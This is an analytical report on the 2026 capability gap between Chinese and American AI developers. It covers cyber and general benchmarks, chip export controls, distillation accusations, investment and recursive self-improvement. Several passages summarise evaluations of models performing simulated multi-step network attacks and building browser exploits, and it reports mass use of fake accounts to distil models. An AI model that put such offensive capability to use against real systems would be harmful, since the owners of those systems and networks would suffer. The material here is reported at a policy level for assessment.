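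For the second kind, the institute built simulated company networks. On one of them, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a second-tier American model that was seven months old. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

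Open models had trailed by six to ten months in the institute's tests for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison only covers models released through February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and the institute does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

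Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was less impressed by DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier on a broader set of benchmarks. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. Days after it ranked first at front-end coding, UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the newest American models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages, according to The Decoder's *Kimi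 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Z.ai then published much better results for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, in tests run by Z.ai itself, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index that covers only cyber skills.

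The two results can both be accurate. CyberGym is one test, and because the flaws it uses are already known, descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data. Nathan Lambert asked whether scores like these could be real for such a small model. His simplest explanation, in his newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building models for longer than almost anyone else. The model does have real skill. In another Epoch test, it built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users.

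The same is true outside security. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines a wide range of benchmarks into one score and updates its ranking as new models appear. The September scores for Chinese models below come from a comparison that the phone maker Xiaomi published when it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, except for DeepSeek's, which the news site VentureBeat reported. The November scores come from Tom's Hardware.

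| Model | Developer | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 58 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September 2026 | 46.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | September 2026 | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | September 2026 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 47 |

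The gap between the best American and best Chinese models appears to have grown from about 12 points to 18 in two months. Some of the growth is real, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released stronger models. But Artificial Analysis also changed its method in the weeks before the November scores. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model invents facts.

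An earlier revision made the test harder. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and GLM-5.3, a newer and better model, scored 45 in September. Two models' scores are comparable on the same day, but subtracting September's gap from November's doesn't show how much the gap changed.

How far DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails American models depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored a third less than Claude Opus 5.5. On the LiveBench benchmark, it scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench to conclude that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

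When the leading models answer most questions correctly, their scores on a test can differ only slightly. If the LiveBench scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's, which makes the two look less evenly matched. Lea also acknowledged that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese and that such rankings change.

### Why a published score can mislead

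It is even harder to estimate a lag from rankings based on votes. On Arena, people vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual chess formula, that gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

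The report also puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). A percentage means little on a scale like Arena's, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Many of the voters' questions are also easy enough for several models to answer well.

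Public benchmarks tend to overstate how good Chinese models are. Developers everywhere can see the questions and train for them, and Epoch's researchers suspect that makers of open models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understated the lag of open models by almost half. Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's own test of furniture assembly, which uses 60 photographs from three builds and which few developers would train for.

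American companies also hold some models back for safety or commercial reasons, so the best model on a public ranking may be well behind the best unreleased one. Chinese companies may do the same, though firms that want attention and users have less reason to.

Other problems make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models on other companies' servers, and a poorly run server can make a model perform worse. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and believes its results slightly understate them. The scores leave out price. One run of UK AISI's network attack test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

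The best single estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones in late 2026 is probably about seven months. Epoch's comparison of the two countries, its recent tests of cyber skills and furniture assembly, and the gap in points it reports all give a figure close to that. The nine months in Tom's Hardware's article is a projection that depends on American restrictions working, and is a reasonable upper estimate for the next year.

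### Chips

Chinese developers got round some of the export controls by renting time on advanced chips in other Asian countries. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, while Z.ai has reportedly delayed its next models because it can't get enough advanced chips.

The delay is the best available evidence that the controls affect what Chinese developers can release, though the company had not confirmed the press reports of it. Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek. He doubts the restrictions are useful because Chinese researchers are skilled at adapting models to domestic chips. Both views could be right at different times, since developers can get a lot out of the chips they have and still run short when they need many more.

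Nvidia's H200, whose import Chinese officials were still debating in early 2026, is older and much slower than the company's newest chip, the Rubin R200.

The main alternative is Huawei. Tom's Hardware compares its coming Ascend 950DT with the Rubin:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at low precision | 2 PFLOPS | 35 to 50 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 4 TB a second | 19.2 to 22 TB a second |
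| Speed of links between chips | 2 TB a second | 2.6 TB a second |

One PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations a second. By this measure, replacing one Rubin would take about 17 to 25 of Huawei's chips, and matching 100,000 Rubins would take around two million. China added about one million AI chips of all kinds in 2024.

Huawei is close to its American competitors only in the links between chips. These links matter because training spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Huawei can therefore make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, as long as its factories can make enough and its software works. DeepSeek is already moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative.

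The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, from the American company xAI, by 148.2 to 147.4, apparently with far less training compute. Epoch estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or 86 times as many, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 also came out six and a half months later, when its developers could use methods that others had published and tested.

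Huawei's new chips are each rated at a quadrillion calculations a second at the precision often used for training. If a cluster of 10,000 reached a third of its rated speed, it could train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in about 20 days. A model the size of Grok 4 would take nearly five years, or about six months with 100,000 chips.

Chinese developers can therefore use modest clusters to repeat what others have done, but they would need far larger ones to be the first to try the most expensive training. The industry ministry plans to support clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips to address this problem. The example also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, which can use more compute than the run itself.

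### Electricity, people and data

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some Americans think this will decide the competition. Zilan Qian disagrees in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and the fast memory that goes with them. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and cheap power helps developers run less efficient chips but does not give them more chips.

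Her argument holds as long as China is short of chips. If Huawei could make millions more of them, each doing less work than Nvidia's, China would need much more electricity to do the same amount of computing, and it would be better placed than most countries to supply it.

She argues that Chinese laboratories are also at a disadvantage in attracting researchers. Some well-known researchers have returned from the United States, including Yao Shunyu and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and pay at Chinese laboratories was roughly an eighth of that at American ones. The chip shortage also makes hiring harder, because researchers want compute for their own ideas.

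China's large population and surveillance system may not give its developers much more training data. Most models start by learning from the same public internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, and the companies that run apps such as WeChat don't share their content. Developers now devote much more computing power to post-training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its work. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. It requires specially made tasks and expert feedback, and Qian thinks China's industry for producing them is at a very early stage.

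### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also use American models to train their own. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers, often including its reasoning, and trains another model to imitate them. This is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Many people in the industry believe Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, though several of the leading companies deny this.

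American companies are making it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. They hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these measures. Mozilla estimated in September that the lag was three to six months, and Tom's Hardware expects that the measures could increase it to about nine.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. A model trained on another model's answers will probably be strongest at whatever those answers covered, and American companies restrict their models' answers about hacking. K3's weakness at hacking fits this explanation, but it could also result from Moonshot choosing to use its compute on coding.

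If the theory is right, Chinese developers depend on American ones in a way that tests of finished models can't show. They could stay a few months behind for years but not get ahead, and cutting them off would leave them further behind. If the denials are true, the new defences will make little difference. The models that Chinese companies release in 2027 will be better evidence than anything available now.

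### Spending and revenue

In early 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results.

This compares one company with four. If three other Chinese companies spent as much as Alibaba, the total would be $70 billion, a little under a tenth of the American total. Alibaba's plan is also older and was made before DeepSeek's success had its full effect on investors. The American figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

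Later Chinese figures don't change the comparison much. DeepSeek's recent funding round of about $14 billion equals about a week of the four American companies' spending. The industry ministry's 3.8-trillion-yuan communications plan comes to a little over $100 billion a year. Not all of that will go into AI, but even the full amount would be about a seventh of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

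Chinese firms pay less than American ones for construction and engineers, but they can't buy the best chips, and Huawei's chips each provide much less computing power. The difference in computing power between the two countries could therefore be smaller or larger than the difference in spending.

Whether companies can keep this up depends on their revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion, while Z.ai took in $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. The first figure is about 600 times the second, though they aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic's scales up a recent period to a full year. Lea thinks the Chinese AI industry may stay unprofitable until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in China, prices keep falling, and chatbots such as DeepSeek's are free.

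Private investors have filled some of the gap for DeepSeek and Z.ai. But the Stanford report puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. A Chinese company that can't pay for new models from sales has to persuade investors or the state to fund each one.

### What Chinese researchers expect

In January 2026 Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, where the host of a panel asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. According to ChinaTalk's translation, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said 20% and called that "very optimistic", while Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance was "quite high" but gave no number.

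Lin's main reason was compute. He said Alibaba used most of its chips to serve customers, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models. American companies have more compute and can therefore risk more of it on ideas that might fail.

Yao said China would need its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and better software for its chips. Chinese companies would also need business customers, at home or abroad, who pay well for the best models. He thought attitudes mattered even more. Chinese teams can usually reproduce an idea within months of someone proving it works, but few people want to work on problems with no known solution, such as giving models long-term memory. Asked which company would probably come up with the next big idea, he named OpenAI.

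He thought part of this difference came from OpenAI's earlier start, since it began this work in 2022 and Chinese companies began in 2023. He also thought Chinese teams pay too much attention to rankings, and he praised DeepSeek for caring more about what works well in practice.

Tang Jie of Z.ai warned against taking comfort from China's success with open models. He said the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their best models closed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap somewhat months later, but outsiders still can't fully assess the closed American models.

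He was more hopeful about the next generation of researchers, whom he considered more willing to take risks. Universities once had almost no AI chips while companies had ten thousand, and he thought the difference might now be only tenfold, which would let more academics test new ideas. He also said the state could help by letting researchers put more time into new work and less into customers' orders, a much smaller request than a national AGI programme.

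Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies built apps like WeChat. He was most optimistic about consumer products. His example supports the idea that China can lead in uses of AI, but WeChat's makers did not have to build the internet first.

All of them had companies, students or investors to encourage, which makes the only number anyone gave, 20%, notably low. But the question was about leading, which is harder than keeping up. Yao's description of teams that copy quickly but seldom go first fits a lag of several months that neither disappears nor grows much.

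Lin thought a shortage of chips might help by forcing companies to design their software and hardware together. Companies with plenty of chips, he said, waste a lot. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models in three years would still be Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A new chip takes that long to develop. He couldn't say, the two teams barely understood each other, and nothing came of the discussion. Models still used Transformers in 2026, and Lin regretted not pushing the chip designers harder. A chip that Alibaba's designers began after the conference would be ready in about 2029, the earliest year the panel's host had asked about.

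## What it costs to be a few months behind

People who want to put applications first think China loses little by being about seven months behind the United States, because a factory can do useful work with a slightly out-of-date model. People who want China to compete at the frontier think the lag could leave the country open to attack, or grow into a gap it can never close.

### How a fast follower saves money

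A fast follower is a developer that reproduces leading capabilities soon after they appear, at lower cost. Much of the saving comes from not repeating other developers' failed experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies often use a large part of their computing power on experiments. Suppose a leader tests 20 ideas at $50 million each and one works. The leader spends $1 billion, while a follower who knows which idea worked spends $50 million. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in January 2026 that once a new approach exists, Chinese teams can improve on parts of it with very few chips, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

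Chinese developers also learn from one another, because many of them publish their models and code. In September 2026 Tang Jie of Z.ai described how agents running on the company's GLM-5.3-Flash model had sped up the software that serves the model to users. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the agents got one idea from reading other groups' code, including a DeepSeek library. They also fixed a rounding bug in the public code for a method Moonshot designed, which now includes the fix.

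Waiting saves money too. One estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. At that rate, a developer who starts seven months after the leader needs a little over half as much compute.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 1/86 of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. The usual gain in efficiency over the six and a half months between them would be less than twofold, so it doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Moonshot was unusually efficient, xAI was wasteful, the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong, or Moonshot used distillation.

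Developers routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers. Training on a stronger model's answers saves compute. If a weak model solves a maths problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developers have to run about 1,000 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. A stronger model that solves the problem half the time needs about two attempts, and its worked steps show the weak model a method as well as an answer.

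### The American complaints

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026).

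US security agencies went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese firms of such campaigns and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. It also objects to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure in DeepSeek's own technical report also excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of developing the model.

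China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics of the American companies point out that they trained on other people's books and articles without permission. An American company, Thinking Machines, has also reportedly distilled a Chinese model, using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model.

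Anthropic can see who uses its services, so its counts deserve some trust, but they don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later that year.

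The volumes suggest that distillation replaces only part of the work. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to about 58 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. A follower would still need a big cluster for pre-training, the first stage of training on text. It would save compute mostly on post-training, but that now takes about half of the leading American companies' compute, so the saving could be large. Anthropic says its research found that distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

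The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot was training on data from an American model within weeks of that model's release.

### What following has won

The best public data on who uses Chinese models abroad come from OpenRouter, an American service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and have exceeded 30% every week since early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, published in July. In the week to 22 November, they processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*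 (2026).

Price is a large part of the reason companies use Chinese models. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions. Free models are not the main cause, because they account for only about a tenth of the traffic to Chinese models, according to calculations in JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026).

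Low prices also mean that Chinese models' large share of tokens brings in a much smaller share of spending. If they cost 75% less than American models and all other models were sold at American prices, Chinese models' 53% of tokens would account for about 22% of spending. Some of that would go to companies that host open-weight models rather than to the developers.

JDN warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, since many firms buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some of the national totals are also incomplete. For one week in October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 19 trillion for American ones and 172 trillion overall. The other 66 trillion are unexplained, so the national totals probably cover only the highest-ranked models.

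Downloads are even harder to interpret. Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to a Xinhua figure in Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*. That is more than one for every person on earth, so software must have made most of them automatically.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese developers have hundreds of millions of users there almost to themselves, but they earn little from those users. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a July conference in Shanghai, that text models and general assistants bring in little revenue in China, while video generation does better. Foreign demand has become the developers' main source of growth. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering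 limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits would hurt the developers in the market they most depend on.

Foreign sales also help the Chinese economy less than the rankings suggest. In his theory of diffusion, Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a technology by using it widely itself, and Lindy, an American company, keeps much of what it saves.

Whether a customer needs the best model depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails to sort. A cheap model sorts 95% of them correctly for $100, and the best model sorts 97% correctly for $400. The best model avoids 2,000 mistakes for an extra $300, so it is worth buying only if the average mistake costs more than 15 cents. Losing a customer complaint costs more than that, but misfiling a newsletter does not. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot makes a similar point when he says that intelligence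 is not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. He has a commercial interest in this view, since he sells expensive tokens, but he is right about work in which mistakes are expensive.

### Hacking, and models that are not for sale

Being a few months behind does more harm in computer security than in business uses such as accounting. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency uses a new model to find 50 unknown flaws in the software that runs China's power grid, and the grid operator's own model can't find them until six months later. The agency has six months to use the flaws, and by then it may have found others. An accounting firm that gets a better model six months late only does its accounts less efficiently until then.

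Chinese developers can't easily learn from the models that American companies keep off the open market. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. The seven Chinese laboratories whose campaigns it has disrupted since February all used models on general sale.

Restriction hasn't stopped Chinese developers from following. Even if Z.ai overstated its claim to have matched Mythos Preview within four months, it made most of the same progress, apparently without access to Mythos. The delay still matters to a government worried about attacks.

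### Z.ai's plan for a model that trains itself

The strongest argument against staying a few months behind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Tang Jie's July 2026 memo on his "Touch High" plan lists "fully self training" as one of four lines of research, with AI systems producing new knowledge by competing against each other, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. He also wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that he has since called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would make human oversight harder.

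In September the company raised about $5 billion and said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. It plans to train each new GLM model in an environment built by the previous one. Models would generate and check their own training data, with people inspecting samples. Agents would collect real tasks, attempt them and write tests for them. Models would also improve the software that trains and runs them.

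Z.ai has published a result for the last of these. In two weeks, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, GLM-5.3-Flash tripled the amount of work its servers could handle. Tang wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest loop already existed. People still set the goals, build the tests and review every high-risk change.

He also explained where the agents got stuck. They could usually write the code but often couldn't identify why a change had made things worse. A 20% drop in output didn't show them where the fault was, and a full test took hours. The engineers therefore gave them quick checks on small parts of the system, which meant that much of the success depended on people who knew what to check. The software for these chips was also immature and poorly documented, so the starting point was low. Serving a model three times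 as fast makes it cheaper to use but not more intelligent.

In the same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI self-improvement, with no dates for the stages. At first an AI system carries out improvements that people have designed. It then chooses how to improve itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. At the last stage it improves the methods it uses to improve itself. Z.ai's loop is at the first stage, or perhaps the start of the second.

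The later stages would need systems that keep learning after their developers release them. Yao of Tencent counts this ability, continual learning, among the unproven ideas that few Chinese teams take on. If an American company solved it first and kept the method secret, Chinese teams would lack the proof and examples they usually start from.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or computing power. They measure a model's abilities in points on Epoch AI's index. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain in training efficiency from better algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, 0.065 points makes it about 1% more productive, which is enough to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency. Progress speeds up on its own if each point adds more than 15%,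 and slows below that unless the company adds people or chips.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive. The authors think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

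However, an average can hide a recent rise, and they think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would have been 19% a point, above the threshold. A twofold gain over the same eight points, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by the research organisation METR, would again give 9%. The answer depends on numbers that only the developers have, and most of those numbers are staff members' opinions of their own work.

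Developers' other measurements point the same way but have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not always mean more progress. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That increase shows that OpenAI values the help, but it is not a measure of how much the help produces.

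The loop could stop if the easiest improvements run out, if models run short of good data, or if research needs so many large experiments that cleverer agents have to wait for chips. A chip limit would make a runaway lead less likely, but it wouldn't help Chinese developers much, since they have fewer chips for experiments. If chips aren't the limit, Z.ai could run its own loop, and what would matter is how long after the Americans it started.

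### Four months at different speeds

If the loop did sustain itself, the same lag would matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with a small difference in technical skill could end up with a large difference in capability and power. Suppose capability is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the leader's model can do tasks of 16 hours. A follower four months behind would be here:

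| Leader's task length doubles every | Doublings behind | Longest task the follower's model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 8 hours |
| 2 months | 2 | 4 hours |
| 1 month | 4 | 1 hour |

With a seven-month lag and monthly doubling, the follower would be seven doublings behind, and its model could manage tasks of about seven and a half minutes.

The table holds the lag at four months. The lag could grow if leaders kept their best models to themselves, or shrink if followers used AI to copy faster. The table also treats capability as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, so a Chinese developer could be far behind in those fields but only slightly behind in running a factory. Chip limits could also end the fast doubling after a few months, giving the follower time to catch up.

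In every row, the follower gets each new capability four months after the leader, however fast the leader moves. The hypothetical trillion-yuan AGI programme broke even only if coming second meant a delay of more than three and a half years, so faster doubling alone doesn't justify it economically. The case for it would have to be that the leader could use a brief but very large advantage to do lasting harm, for example by breaking into Chinese networks or blocking China's access to the next generation of chips.

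## Whether a state-led AGI programme would work

Even if being first to AGI mattered enormously, a national programme would be worth having only if it helped China reach AGI sooner than Chinese companies would on their own. The trillion-yuan example assumed that it would. A programme could also slow China down if officials got in the way of the people who now build the models. Much depends on what the state would do, which advocates rarely spell out.

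### Five kinds of programme

| Design | What the state would do | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | Put chips from many owners into a few big clusters and decide who uses them | Allows training runs too large for any one company | Companies lose machines that serve their customers |
| National laboratory | Hire researchers and give them a budget and a long-term goal | Suits research that has no customer yet, including safety | Pay is lower than at companies, and much depends on the director's choice of method |
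| Funding for chosen firms | Buy shares in them or give them grants | Leaves experienced managers in charge | Officials may choose badly, spread the money thinly or interfere |
| Guaranteed purchases | Promise to buy any system that meets a set standard | Public money pays only for results | Somebody has to write the standard |
| Merged laboratories | Combine private developers into one company under state control | Ends duplicated work | Ends rivalry too, and the best staff may leave |

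The government already pools compute for scientists. In December 2025 it launched an AI agent that runs on the national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). A researcher describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into tasks, allocates computing power and runs simulations. More than a thousand institutions could use it. The launch came a month after the US president, Donald Trump, ordered the Genesis Mission, a national platform for AI research. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026), from CGAIG, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the mission as a form of mobilisation.

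A network like this works well for running thousands of separate jobs that each fit on one site. Frontier training needs chips close together, so to pursue AGI the state would have to move chips to one site or build new clusters.

*Building Foundational Public Infrastructure for AI Compute, Research, and Data* (Li, 2025), also from Fudan, makes a more modest proposal. China would learn from the US national laboratories and provide compute, trusted data and safety testing as permanent public infrastructure. University researchers would benefit most, and Alibaba would keep its chips.

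Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing is the closest China has to a national AGI laboratory. According to Johnson, the city government and the science and education ministries have backed it. It has recruited about 30 leading scientists who studied at American and British research universities, according to CSET, so the state can attract good people. But the institute also shows the danger of relying on one director. When Zhu asked for an AGI moonshot in March 2023, he had already decided against building large language models. Had the state agreed and put him in charge, the money would have gone to his method less than two years before DeepSeek released R1. Zhu may still be right, but a country with several developers doesn't have to rely on his method alone.

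The most drastic design is to merge the laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each try a different idea for the next big advance, and each idea has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If the state merged them into one laboratory that used all its chips on a single idea, and this doubled the idea's odds, the chance would be 40%. The merger lowers the chance of success in this example, but it would raise it if the advance needed more chips than any of the five had, because their separate chances would then be close to zero.

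The five might also be less independent than the example assumes. Yao Shunyu of Tencent complains that Chinese teams tend to work on ideas that someone else has already proved. If all five were copying the same American method, merging them would lose little variety. So the case for a merger is stronger if China mainly needs to repeat very expensive work than if it needs new ideas.

### The bomb, the satellite and the new national system

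Advocates of mobilisation usually point to "Two Bombs, One Satellite". China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955. Soviet specialists helped at first, but Moscow withdrew them in 1960. Two years later the Party created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could order ministries, factories and the army to supply what the scientists needed. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

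The whole effort took about 15 years. Zhu used a similar period in his 2023 proposal, calling AGI the high ground of international competition for "the next ten to twenty years" (ChinaTalk's translation).

The "new national system" is the Party's attempt to keep that concentration of effort in an economy with many private companies. Mao's government owned the laboratories and factories and could assign people to them. In the new version, as Johnson describes it, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards for testing models, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

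Xi spoke about the new national system twice in early 2026. On 30 January he led a Politburo study session on future industries, where Yu Xiaohui, the institute head who later wrote in Qiushi about catching up within a cycle or two, gave the briefing. Xi called for full use of the system, according to the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. But he also said that companies had to play the leading role and that resources should flow to them. He warned that future industries take a long time to develop and carry high market risks.

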